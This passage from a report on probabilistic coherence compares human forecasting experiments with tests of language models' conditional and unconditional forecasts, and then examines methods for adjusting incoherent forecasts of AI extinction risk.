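Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pull towards 50% without any faulty memory. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and knocked it off its stick shouldn't conclude that they will succeed every time. One case is weak evidence, so it makes sense to hedge. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N cases and counts the number S in which the event happens. The person then adds a small amount, β, to the count on each side:

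estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for someone who began by considering every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible. The average estimate is again (1 − 2d)p + d, with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so the two models can't be distinguished by their average unconditional forecasts. If β is 1, an error rate of 1% corresponds to imagining 98 cases. Someone who imagined only ten futures, none of them with an extinction, would still put the probability of extinction at one in twelve, or about 8%.

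Hedging improves accuracy when people have few cases to go on, but it makes their estimates less coherent. After the one successful throw, the person would put the probability of hitting the coconut and knocking it off at two thirds, and of hitting it without knocking it off at one third. These should add up to the probability of hitting it at all, but they add up to 100%, and the person puts that probability at only two thirds. Zhu and colleagues point out that a different prior would avoid this, but it requires a different formula for each type of question. They suspect that people use one formula for everything because it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination.

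The two models disagree about conditional forecasts. In the Bayesian sampler, a person judging P(U|C) imagines only cases in which C holds, then hedges as usual. The law no longer holds exactly on average, and the predicted gap can be written as:

implied P(U) − stated P(U) = d(1 − 2d) × (1 − 2P(C)) × (P(U|C) − P(U|not C))

If the condition is less likely than not and raises the risk, the stated forecast will be too low. Many AI questions fit that description, including the running example, in which the forecaster said 2% and the other answers implied 4.4%. But the predicted gap is small, because the factor d(1 − 2d) can't exceed one eighth. For true values of 30%, 10% and 2%, the average gap is at most 0.4 percentage points, so hedging could not produce an average gap as large as the 2.4 points in the example.

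Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Warwick. Each participant answered every question three times, and Zhu and colleagues averaged the three answers before testing the law, which removes some of the random error. In the first experiment, 59 people judged "icy" and "frosty", which are uncommon and go together, and "normal" and "typical", which are common and go together. The formula predicts a stated forecast that is too low for icy and frosty days and too high for normal and typical ones. In the second experiment, 84 people judged pairs that are only mildly related, for which the predicted gap is close to zero. The table gives the average residual divided by the standard deviation across people, calculated from the published test statistics:

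| Pair | People | Law tested one way | Law tested the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, frosty | 59 | −0.37 | −0.61 |
| Normal, typical | 59 | +0.62 | +0.07 |
| Cold, rainy | 84 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Windy, cloudy | 84 | +0.03 | +0.15 |

Only the first three figures, reading along the rows, differ reliably from zero, and all three have the predicted sign. This is good evidence that some violations are systematic, since purely random errors would have cancelled out. It also suggests that the Dublin students did so well on average because most pairs of weather events are not closely enough related to produce a noticeable gap.

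These results warrant caution because "icy" and "frosty" are almost synonyms, and people may find it puzzling to be asked how likely a typical day is to be normal. Participants in the second experiment also judged "warm" and "snowy", a strongly related pair that should have produced a clear gap, but Zhu and colleagues did not analyse those answers.

The experiments also don't settle whether people hedge or misremember. The Bayesian sampler explained average answers better for 40 of the 59 people in the first experiment and 52 of the 84 in the second. It explained the full spread of each person's answers better only if people imagine no more than about 17 cases. When Zhu and colleagues allowed larger samples, the two models tied in the first experiment and the random-error model did better in the second. They also note that the random-error model would make the same average predictions as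 the Bayesian sampler if it were changed so that people imagine only cases in which the condition holds. So the systematic gaps may have more to do with how people handle conditions than with why their estimates drift towards 50%.

### What a question brings to mind

The wording of a question affects which cases a person thinks of, whereas both models assume that every question draws on the same pool of cases. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) reviews evidence that people often have no stored probability to report. They work one out when asked, using the small amount of relevant knowledge that comes to mind most easily, and stop once they feel confident enough. They can therefore give conflicting answers on different occasions without having changed their minds.

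Questions about likelihood seem to make people look for causes. In a 1984 experiment that Wyer and Albarracin describe, participants read a jumbled list of statements, some of them causally linked, such as one about heavy trucks destroying road surfaces and another about a possible cut in the weight limit for cargo. Some participants then judged how likely the effect was, and others judged how desirable it was. Several days later, participants who recalled the effect were more likely to recall the cause too, but only among those who had judged likelihood. By the same process, someone asked for the chance of extinction from AI may think of one way it could happen and base the answer mostly on that. A conditional question describes a way it could happen, possibly one the person would not have thought of.

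In experiments on "unpacking", a question lists particular ways for an event to occur. When people separately judge the chances of dying from a heart attack, cancer and other natural causes, the total almost always exceeds their estimate for natural causes as a whole. The random-error model explains this without giving imagination a special role, because each extra part adds the error rate, d, to the total again. With an error rate of 1%, an extinction risk of 0.2% would get an average estimate of 1.2% as a single question but a total of about 5.2% when split into five causes.

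The other kind of unpacking involves only one judgment. People give different answers for "a lawyer" and "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer", although the two descriptions cover the same people. Misremembering at a fixed rate can't explain this. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to where people start searching for examples. Typical examples in the question help people find more cases, which raises the estimate, while obscure ones lead them to search in unproductive places, which lowers it. *The samplr package*, a recent paper on software for modelling such searches, also reports that estimates are lower when the question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones. Describing a path to an outcome therefore makes the outcome seem likelier only if people find the path easy to imagine.

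A specific description can seem more likely than a general one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", even though every such word also has "n" in sixth place, because words ending in "ing" are easier to recall.

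These experiments concern different descriptions of one event, so applying them to conditional forecasts is an extrapolation. But if a condition works like a vivid example, that would explain an average gap like the one in the running example better than random error or hedging does. People may imagine a whole story when they read "extinction, if AI has already killed a million people", but only one or two vague possibilities when they read "extinction by 2100". P(U|C) would then be high compared with P(U), so the implied forecast would exceed the stated one. The relative risk would also be too large, whereas random error and hedging make it too small. A technical condition, such as a rate of revenue growth, might have little effect or the opposite effect.

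### Supposing an event and learning that it happened

A conditional forecast should match the forecast a person would make after learning only that the condition is true. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people's conditional forecasts do this. In each of the first two experiments, 40 Princeton students briefly saw 20 cards, each showing an animal and a coloured square, and then drew one without looking at it. Half the students were then shown part of their card, for example a green square, and estimated the chance that the animal was a dog. The other half made the same estimate but only supposed that the square was green.

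Both groups' estimates averaged about 50%, but students who had seen part of the card were closer to the truth. Their estimates were off by an average of 9 points in the first experiment, compared with 16 for those who only supposed. In the second experiment, which used different cards, the average errors were 13 and 21 points.

The third experiment, with 60 students, is more like political or technological forecasting. It concerned the 1992 US presidential election, which few people aged about 20 could have remembered. For one group, the experimenter looked up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular swing state and showed the student the result. The student then estimated the chance that the result was the same in another state. A second group was asked to suppose the first result without learning it, and a control group heard nothing about a first state.

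| Group | Average estimate | Average penalty (Brier rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |

The average estimate moved by 13 points when people learned the result and by 2 points when they only supposed it. The 2-point change is not reliably different from zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people struggle to imagine what they would think if they really believed the condition.

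Some of the 13-point difference could come from the learning group's extra knowledge of how Clinton had done. Each student answered questions on five pairs of states, so by the last pair a student in the learning group knew five real results, while a student in the supposing group knew none. The card experiments don't have this problem because every pack was new, and the students who only supposed did worse there too.

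Weak supposing does not necessarily make forecasts incoherent. Say a person's P(U) is 4.4%, and it would move to 10% if AGI arrived and 2% if it didn't, with a 30% chance of AGI. If supposing moves the person only halfway from 4.4%, the conditional forecasts become 7.2% and 3.2%. Their weighted average is still 0.3 × 7.2% + 0.7 × 3.2% = 4.4%. Someone who ignores the condition and answers 4.4% three times is also coherent. But in both cases the conditional forecasts understate how far the person would move if AGI actually arrived.

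### Why AI forecasts may differ

Most of these experiments asked students about familiar events of moderate probability. Participants in the weather experiments could draw on thousands of remembered days, but people have no memories of human extinction to draw on. They can imagine futures instead, but rare outcomes seldom turn up in a small sample. An outcome with a true probability of 0.2% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 imagined futures.

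The error rates from these experiments don't apply to AI forecasts either. The Dublin results imply an error rate, d, of about 23.5%. At that rate, an event with a 0.2% chance would get an average estimate of nearly 24%. Since the model's average estimate can never be lower than d, the superforecasters who put extinction from AI at 0.25% on average would need an error rate about a hundredth as large. They seem more likely to have reached their answers another way, such as by comparing extinction with other rare disasters or by multiplying probabilities on paper. The weather experiments also used scales marked from 0 to 100, so they couldn't distinguish 0.2% from 0.4%.

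Even if the random-error model is right, its errors cancel only in averages, and most AI surveys report medians. Suppose many people each estimate the probability of an outcome by imagining 20 futures and counting the ones where it happens. If the true probability is 0.2% and d is 1%, about 79% of them would count none and answer 0%, while the rest would answer 5% or more. The mean answer would be 1.2% and the median 0%. A residual calculated from medians could therefore be large even if nobody has a systematic bias.

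Researchers would need each respondent's signed residual, and preferably repeated answers to the same questions, to tell noise from bias in AI forecasts. Random errors should average out over repetitions, while an effect of wording should remain and change when the condition is reworded. Repeating questions is easier with language models, which researchers have examined for some of the same patterns.

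### Are coherent people more accurate?

More coherent people aren't necessarily more accurate in practice, even though a perfectly accurate set of forecasts is also coherent. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) compared 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts recruited from a forum for online professionals. Participants estimated how often three cards dealt from a pack would fit descriptions such as all one suit, two suits or three suits. They also judged the same probabilities for coloured balls drawn from an urn. They gave each answer as a number out of 1,000 and had a minute per question, to discourage calculation.

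Each set of three descriptions covered every possible deal exactly once, so the three answers should have added up to 1,000. Zhu and colleagues measured incoherence by how far the total was from 1,000. They compared each person's coherence on one set with the same person's accuracy on a different set, because using the same answers for both could create a correlation even among people who responded at random.

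The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the novices and occasional players. Within each group, more coherent people also tended to be more accurate. Of the 30 correlations calculated for each group, 25 were reliably positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and none was reliably negative.

Coherence was less strongly correlated with accuracy for errors more like violations of the one-sided bound P(U) ≥ P(C)P(U|C). Some people judged three of a kind to be more likely than three different suits, even though three cards of the same rank always have different suits. Among experts, making fewer such errors had an average correlation of 0.24 with accuracy, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. For the other two groups, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.18 and could have been due to chance.

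Earlier studies had mostly found no relationship between coherence and accuracy. One of them asked 125 economists about prostate cancer and found a correlation of −0.06. Zhu and colleagues simulated that study with the Bayesian sampler and found that it had only a 21% chance of detecting the weak positive relationship their model predicts. Another study had 35 students forecast matches in the 1989 World Snooker Championship. Two of its three measures of coherence would have correlated with accuracy even if the students had answered at random. The third measure, which would not have, had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy. This is the only one of these results that concerns forecasts of real events and avoids the problem of shared answers.

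Poker experience doesn't seem to explain the link, since it also appeared among people who had never played, and controlling for recent play hardly changed it. Zhu and colleagues think that some people consider more cases before answering, because of greater mental capacity or motivation, and that this improves both coherence and accuracy. Their recruitment fits this explanation but may also have selected for unusually motivated experts, since only 306 of the 906 people from the poker forum who began the unpaid survey finished it.

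If they are right, coherence indicates care more than knowledge. An expert who learns the correct probabilities without considering more cases would become more accurate but no more coherent. An earlier study of doctors found that pattern. Superforecasters, whom other researchers have found to be more coherent than most people on standard reasoning problems, have no special expertise in most of the subjects they forecast. The 2022 results therefore give some support to giving coherent forecasters more weight, but they come from a game in which the correct answers are fixed and the experts have seen very many deals.

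## What tests of language models show

Asking the same question repeatedly can separate random error from lasting inconsistency, but people remember their earlier answers. Language models avoid this problem because a researcher can ask each question in a fresh session, where the model has no access to its other answers. The researcher can also repeat or reword the question as often as the budget allows. One of the seven models that Potash tested in October 2026 answered 1,890 prompts for 62 cents.

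Fresh sessions also keep a model from working out its last answer from its earlier ones. Many of Good Judgment's superforecasters probably worked out their overall probability for Carlsmith's six premises that way.

### How Potash tested seven models

Potash's test grew out of a proposal by the organisation LawZero for a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities, so that its direct answer to a question should match the average of its answers under each possible explanation, weighted by the probability of each explanation. Potash tested whether leading models already do this without such training.

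In each test item, the model reads some records and estimates the chance of an outcome that depends on a hidden fact. In the textile-plant item described earlier, the hidden fact is whether a newspaper is careful. In another group, an inspection log is consistent with three possible faults in a pump, and the model estimates the chance that the pump fails within 30 days. A third group uses claims made up of several smaller claims, with invented names so that models can't answer from memory. Some items give every probability as a number, while others use words such as "usually".

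When the hidden fact has two possible states, the test takes five separate calls: one for the outcome, one for each state, and one for the outcome given each state. The conditional questions ask the model to suppose that it has learned the fact from a completely reliable check. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main comparison covers 90 items. The table gives the average size of the residual, ignoring its sign, along with three other measures:

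| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean residual (percentage points) | Rewording noise | Persistent residual, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
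| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. Both are reliably more coherent than the bottom three.

### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

The last two columns come from items that Potash asked in three wordings. Suppose a model's residuals on one item are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1. They average zero, so the model's answers are unstable but show no inconsistency that persists across wordings. If the residuals are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, its answers are inconsistent by about 0.3 however the question begins.

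Three noisy residuals seldom average exactly zero, even when the model is coherent underneath. Potash therefore subtracts the part that noise alone would produce:

(persistent residual)² = mean of (average residual over three wordings)² − (rewording noise)² / 3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but noise accounts for nearly nine tenths of the first term on the right for GLM and only about half for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence, but it would not remove the part of Gemini's that does not come from noise.

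These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items. Claude Opus 5.5's persistent residual is estimated at zero, but the interval reaches 0.14, so it may be no lower than GPT-6.1 Sol's. The three wordings also differ only in their opening phrase, such as "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that", so a misleading description of the hidden fact would affect all three and count as persistent incoherence. Each wording was tried only once, so the noise includes any variation between answers to identical prompts.

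Most of the persistent incoherence varies from item to item. Gemini's persistent residual is 0.28, but its direct answers average only 0.11 below its implied ones because many of the errors cancel out. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek, the direct answers are slightly higher than the implied ones on average. A fixed correction, such as raising every direct answer by a tenth, would therefore help little. The Dublin weather experiment did not settle whether the students' errors were random or each student was consistently wrong in their own way. Potash's results show that an average near zero can hide persistent contradictions, at least in models.

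### Which questions cause trouble

When an item was a pure calculation, with every probability stated and a single hidden fact, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055. With vague wording alone, on pump items described in words, six of the seven models had mean residuals of at most 0.11. When vague wording was combined with claims made of several parts, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, but was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

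These compound claims resemble Carlsmith's chain of premises because the whole claim is true only if every part is. If the hidden fact is one of the parts, the whole claim is false whenever that part is false, so the implied forecast is P(C)P(U|C). In one item, a part has a 48.7% chance of being true, and the whole claim has a 93.9% chance if that part is true. Multiplying these gives 45.7%, which equals the correct answer apart from rounding.

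Carlsmith's critics expect direct estimates to be higher than products. On compound claims with stated probabilities, Haiku's direct answers were higher by 0.22 in log-odds. On compound claims described in words, DeepSeek's were 0.19 higher, but Gemini's were 0.32 lower. These results don't support the idea that splitting a claim into parts always pushes the estimate in one direction, though half of the comparisons used a source's reliability as the hidden fact and so are not a pure test of chains.

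Potash also included a few items about causes. Two models erred on one that asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on it. The right answer was 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share of slow-charged batteries in the records that had kept their capacity. That figure is too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the production line where it worked better. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models confused a conditional probability with the effect of an action. A reader of AI forecasts might likewise take a forecast that extinction is more likely if some policy passes to mean that the policy would raise the risk.

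### Do large residuals mean large errors?

Potash knew the right answers, so he could compare each residual with the error of the direct answer. Within every model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was 0.1 or less.

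Part of this correlation is arithmetic, as Potash points out, because the residual is the direct answer minus the implied one and so includes any error in the direct answer. If both answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct error would be about 0.37, even if no item were harder than any other. Haiku's 0.40 is barely above that. The higher figures suggest that some items make models both incoherent and inaccurate, but the real baseline is uncertain because a model's two errors on the same item are rarely independent.

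A large residual is a useful warning even if the correlation is entirely arithmetical, because at least one of the two answers must be far off, but it doesn't show which. When Gemini's residual exceeded 0.5, its direct answer was usually worse, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for the implied answer. For Haiku, the implied answer was worse, at 1.41 against 0.89. Over all items, the implied answer was closer to the truth between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model, so always choosing it would have been slightly worse than always choosing the direct answer.

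### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers measure its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, about 400 and 500 per answer, while DeepSeek, the third most coherent, used 16,900. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models come from different companies and ran at different effort settings.

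Potash therefore also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model, which keeps the difficulty constant. The amount of reasoning a wording prompted was barely correlated with coherence (−0.08 to +0.13). This is better evidence, but it covers only the natural variation in reasoning length at one effort setting, so it doesn't show the effect of raising that setting.

All these items are puzzles that supply the evidence. Their true probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, while many AI forecasts concern outcomes with probabilities below 1%, for which nobody has a table of records. Models that do well on the puzzles may do worse on such forecasts.

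### Checks on real forecasting questions

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested language models on forecasts of real events. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, all about events that happened after the models' training data ended. A language model then combined the questions into logically related sets and rejected unrelated pairs. One set, from a further batch of questions with a 2028 horizon, covers whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and how likely that is if the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026 and if they do not.

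They scored each set by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker, a trader who always quotes a price and moves it as people buy and sell. Because the price moves, the profit is finite. For a forecast of P(C), one of P(U|C) and one of P(U and C), the guaranteed profit is:

−2 × ln( √(m × j) + √((1 − m) × (1 − j)) )

Here m is P(C)P(U|C) and j is the stated P(U and C). If they are equal, the expression in brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. If m is 3% and j is 2%, the profit is about 0.001. Paleka and colleagues count a set as a failure only if the profit is at least 0.01, which is the profit from someone who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The running example of 30%, 10%, 2% and 2% would score about 0.005 and pass. Their failure rates therefore understate contradictions about rare outcomes.

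Three of their ten checks use conditional forecasts. The table gives failure rates for two OpenAI models of that period, and the correlation across forecasters between average violation and average Brier penalty:

| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o mini, news questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
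| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 27% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Chain rule, two events | 41% | 66% | 88% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three events | 30% | 54% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Violations of the chain rule correlated strongly with inaccuracy, but violations of the law of total probability hardly did. One likely reason is that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the law of total probability but violates the chain rule, which requires 25% (50% × 50%) for the joint event. The contrast may also depend on how violations are measured. Under an alternative measure that treats forecasts as noisy samples, the correlation for the law of total probability rises to 0.77 on platform questions but remains low, at 0.06, on news questions.

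Potash's correlations don't contradict this result, because he compared items answered by the same model, while Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters. They tested only about a dozen forecasters, and several were the same model with and without written reasoning. Some of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because stronger models are better at both.

### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

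If incoherent forecasters are less accurate, making them coherent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, to try this with GPT-4o mini. Given a question, it generates related questions, collects the model's forecast for each, finds the coherent set that earns the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and returns that set's answer to the original question. The fuller version of the paper gives the Brier penalties on news questions, where lower is better and the unaided model scored 0.185:

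| Rule imposed | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total probability | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

The program usually became more consistent on the rule it was enforcing, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy. Making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% made the forecasts worse. It also raised the failure rate on the two-event chain rule from 88% to 96% after four rounds.

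Imposing the law of total probability looks more promising, though the gain may have little to do with coherence. One round of imposing the rewording rule, which only averages two answers in log-odds, achieved about two thirds as much improvement. The law of total probability uses three extra forecasts, so some of its benefit probably comes from averaging out noise.

The scoring theorem does not promise any gain here, because it concerns the total penalty for a whole set of forecasts and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of them. (The next section takes up a newer correction method, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026).)

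### Newer models and stock returns

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models newer than those in the 2024 test. The models estimated the chance that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each prompt, sent in a fresh session, gave 60 days of past returns and asked about one event. The paper measures incoherence by adjusting all 14 forecasts for a share until they are coherent, while keeping the largest adjustment to any one forecast as small as possible. That largest adjustment averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

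More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The test included forecasts of single and combined events but no conditional forecasts, so it is closer to the chain-rule checks than to checks of the law of total probability.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its contradictions were mostly not random. Adding one irrelevant remark, that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased them, and adding a few such remarks increased them about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated them. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, incoherence was three to four times its usual level. The longer horizon may be the cause, but those prompts were also more complicated because they asked the model to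 assume that the company would still be listed.

### Do models err the way people do?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the incoherence of models' probability judgments with the pattern psychologists had found in people. They gave 24 pairs of events to four models, including GPT-4. Half the pairs were about English weather and half about politics, technology and society. The models estimated the probabilities of single and combined events, and Zhu and Griffiths combined the estimates into sums that should equal zero if the estimates are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

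As with people, the result was close to zero when a sum had equal numbers of plus and minus signs. It was positive with one extra plus sign and larger with two. Both the random-error model and the Bayesian sampler predict this. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but they accept that their data don't show which model is better.

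The resemblance between model and human errors is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Zhu and Griffiths observe that someone who answered 50% to everything would show the same pattern. Models also learn from human-written text, so they could reproduce human errors through a different process. In Potash's tests of conditional forecasts, models leaned in different directions, which a single common bias would not explain.

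### Tests on AI questions

No published test appears to have asked language models for all four probabilities needed to check a forecast about an AI outcome against the law of total probability. Zhu and Griffiths included a pair of questions on whether generative AI would be a trillion-dollar market and whether doctors could prescribe AI-designed antibiotics by 2025, but they reported results for all 24 pairs together. *Value Leakage* (2026) collected 21,000 answers per model on whether large language models will lead to AGI by 2035, varying the wording and which AI company a sceptical post tagged. It asked for only one probability, so its answers can't be checked this way.

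The largest collection of model forecasts about AI risk also can't be used to test for incoherence between conditional and unconditional forecasts, because it includes no conditional ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

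Kauk's data show that a proper test would need to average several runs of each question. Only a little over half of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest from differences between identical runs. A residual calculated from one answer to each question could therefore be mostly noise. Averaging five runs raised reliability from 0.54 to 0.85.

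A harder problem is that models may be repeating estimates they have memorized. In 18% of the explanations, models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers largely echo what people have written. Published estimates of extinction risk are common, but estimates that depend on a particular condition, such as a million deaths from AI by 2050, are rare. A model might therefore repeat a familiar figure for P(U) and work out P(U|C) from scratch. The two could conflict every time, more because of what the model has read than because of how it reasons. Potash avoids this problem by using invented names, but that method doesn't work for questions about the real future of AI.

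### What models can reveal about people

Model results can't show how often human forecasters are incoherent. Models differ from people in memory, motivation and arithmetic, and incoherence varies so much between models that one model's results are a poor guide even to another's. The largest mean residual among Potash's seven models is 4.5 times the smallest. On Andrews and Sarkar's own measure, the ratio across their 15 models is about 100.

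A panel of models also cannot substitute for a panel of experts. In Kauk's comparison, the AI researchers' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times that of the models. Averaging the answers of models that nearly agree would produce little of the incoherence that averaging created for Anna and Ben, so a panel of models would understate the incoherence that averaging can create in a survey of experts.

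Asking a model each question in a fresh session also limits the comparison with human forecasters. Someone answering a survey can look back at earlier answers and keep them consistent, which is closer to giving a model all the questions at once. Separate sessions are more like forecasting on a platform such as Metaculus, where a person may see linked questions months apart.

Models are more useful for testing questions and methods before anyone pays experts to answer. If several models that are usually coherent give contradictory forecasts on one set of AI questions, even when the questions are reworded, the set may contain mismatched dates or definitions that would lead people to give inconsistent answers too. Surveys of people could also use Potash's method of separating noise from persistent incoherence, by rewording some questions and asking them again once respondents have forgotten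 their first answers.

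## Whether correcting the numbers afterwards improves accuracy

Two methods can correct contradictory forecasts using only the recorded numbers, which helps because readers of published forecasts can seldom ask the forecasters to reconsider. Coherent adjustment changes a set of forecasts as little as possible to make it coherent. Coherence weighting gives more weight in the group's average to people whose own answers were closer to coherent. Both have improved accuracy in experiments on questions with known answers, but hardly any of those experiments used conditional forecasts, and none appears to have concerned long-range AI risk.

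### How coherent adjustment works

An analyst looks for the coherent set of answers nearest to the stated ones. In the running example, a set is coherent if P(C), P(U|C), P(U|not C) and P(U) satisfy the law of total probability. The analyst usually measures distance as the sum of the squared changes.

For the forecasts of 30%, 10%, 2% and 2%, the table compares the three single-number repairs mentioned earlier with several least-squares solutions:

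| Repair | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated forecasts) | 30% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Change only P(U) | 30% | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Change only P(U\|C) | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Change only P(C) | 0% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Least squares, all four trusted equally | 29.9% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Least squares, changes to P(U) cost ten times as much | 29.6% | 8.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
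| Least squares in log-odds | 26.3% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Least squares on joint probabilities | 30% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

If we trust all four numbers equally, each one moves according to how much it helps to close the gap. The gap closes by one point for each point added to P(U), by 0.7 for each point taken off P(U|not C), by 0.3 for each point taken off P(U|C), and by only 0.08 for each point taken off P(C). P(U) moves most and P(C) hardly at all. P(U|not C) falls by more than half, although the forecaster's answers give no reason to think it was the mistaken one.

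An analyst who thinks the forecaster considered P(U) most carefully can penalize changes to it more heavily. With a penalty ten times as high, P(U) rises only to 2.5%, but P(U|not C) falls to zero. The repaired forecasts then rule out extinction by AI unless AGI arrives by 2070, which the forecaster never said.

The last row uses the same information in a different form. The forecaster's answers imply 3% for "AGI and extinction" and 1.4% for "extinction without AGI". Least squares divides the 2.4-point gap between their sum and P(U) equally, moving each of the three numbers by 0.8 points. The resulting extinction risk is 2.8% instead of 3.5%. The result therefore depends on which equivalent numbers the forecaster reported, which violates content invariance, a requirement Hess and Levine proposed for pooling.

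All seven repairs are coherent, but their estimates of the risk of extinction range from 2% to 4.4%. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) describes a similar problem in business forecasting. Two shops have sales forecasts of 40 and 60, and management says the total must be 85. Cutting both forecasts by the same amount gives 32.5 and 52.5, while cutting the less certain one more gives 28 and 57. Both pairs add up to 85, so that requirement alone gives the shops no basis for choosing between them. But if the shops stock those amounts, expected costs are 17% higher with the second pair, because running out is especially expensive at the first shop.

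### Why conditional forecasts are harder to adjust

When every forecast is unconditional, the coherent sets of forecasts form a solid with flat faces, like the tetrahedron described earlier. Hess and Levine prove that, for the usual distance measures, such a solid contains exactly one point nearest to the original forecasts. That point also has a lower total penalty than they do, whatever happens, by the theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

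The law of total probability multiplies each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition, as in P(C)P(U|C). Because of these products, the coherent sets of forecasts form a curved surface, so averaging two of them can give an incoherent set, as it did for Anna and Ben.

Because of the curve, a repair is also not guaranteed to improve the score. Under de Finetti's conditional version of the Brier rule, the equal-trust repair in the table lowers the total penalty in three of the four possible futures, but raises it from 0.5004 to 0.5022 in the fourth, where AGI arrives and extinction doesn't follow. The coherent rival from the earlier discussion of scoring doesn't raise the penalty in any of the four. It comes from a version of least squares that weights the change to each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition.

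There may be more than one nearest set of coherent forecasts. Suppose someone answers 50% for P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) but 90% for P(U), and the analyst trusts the 90% completely. One least-squares solution raises P(C) to 68%, P(U|C) to 98% and P(U|not C) to 73%. Another lowers P(C) to 32% and raises P(U|C) to 73% and P(U|not C) to 98%. The two solutions are equally close to the original answers, but they differ on whether the condition is likely and whether it raises or lowers the risk.

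### Adjusting a group's averages

Adjusting averages can produce a forecast that nobody in the group would accept. Equal-trust least squares changes Anna and Ben's averages of 50%, 21%, 1% and 3% to 48.9%, 18.1%, 0% and 8.9%. The adjusted 8.9% risk of extinction is well above both Anna's 5% and Ben's 1%. Both also gave a 1% risk without AGI, which the adjustment cuts to 0%.

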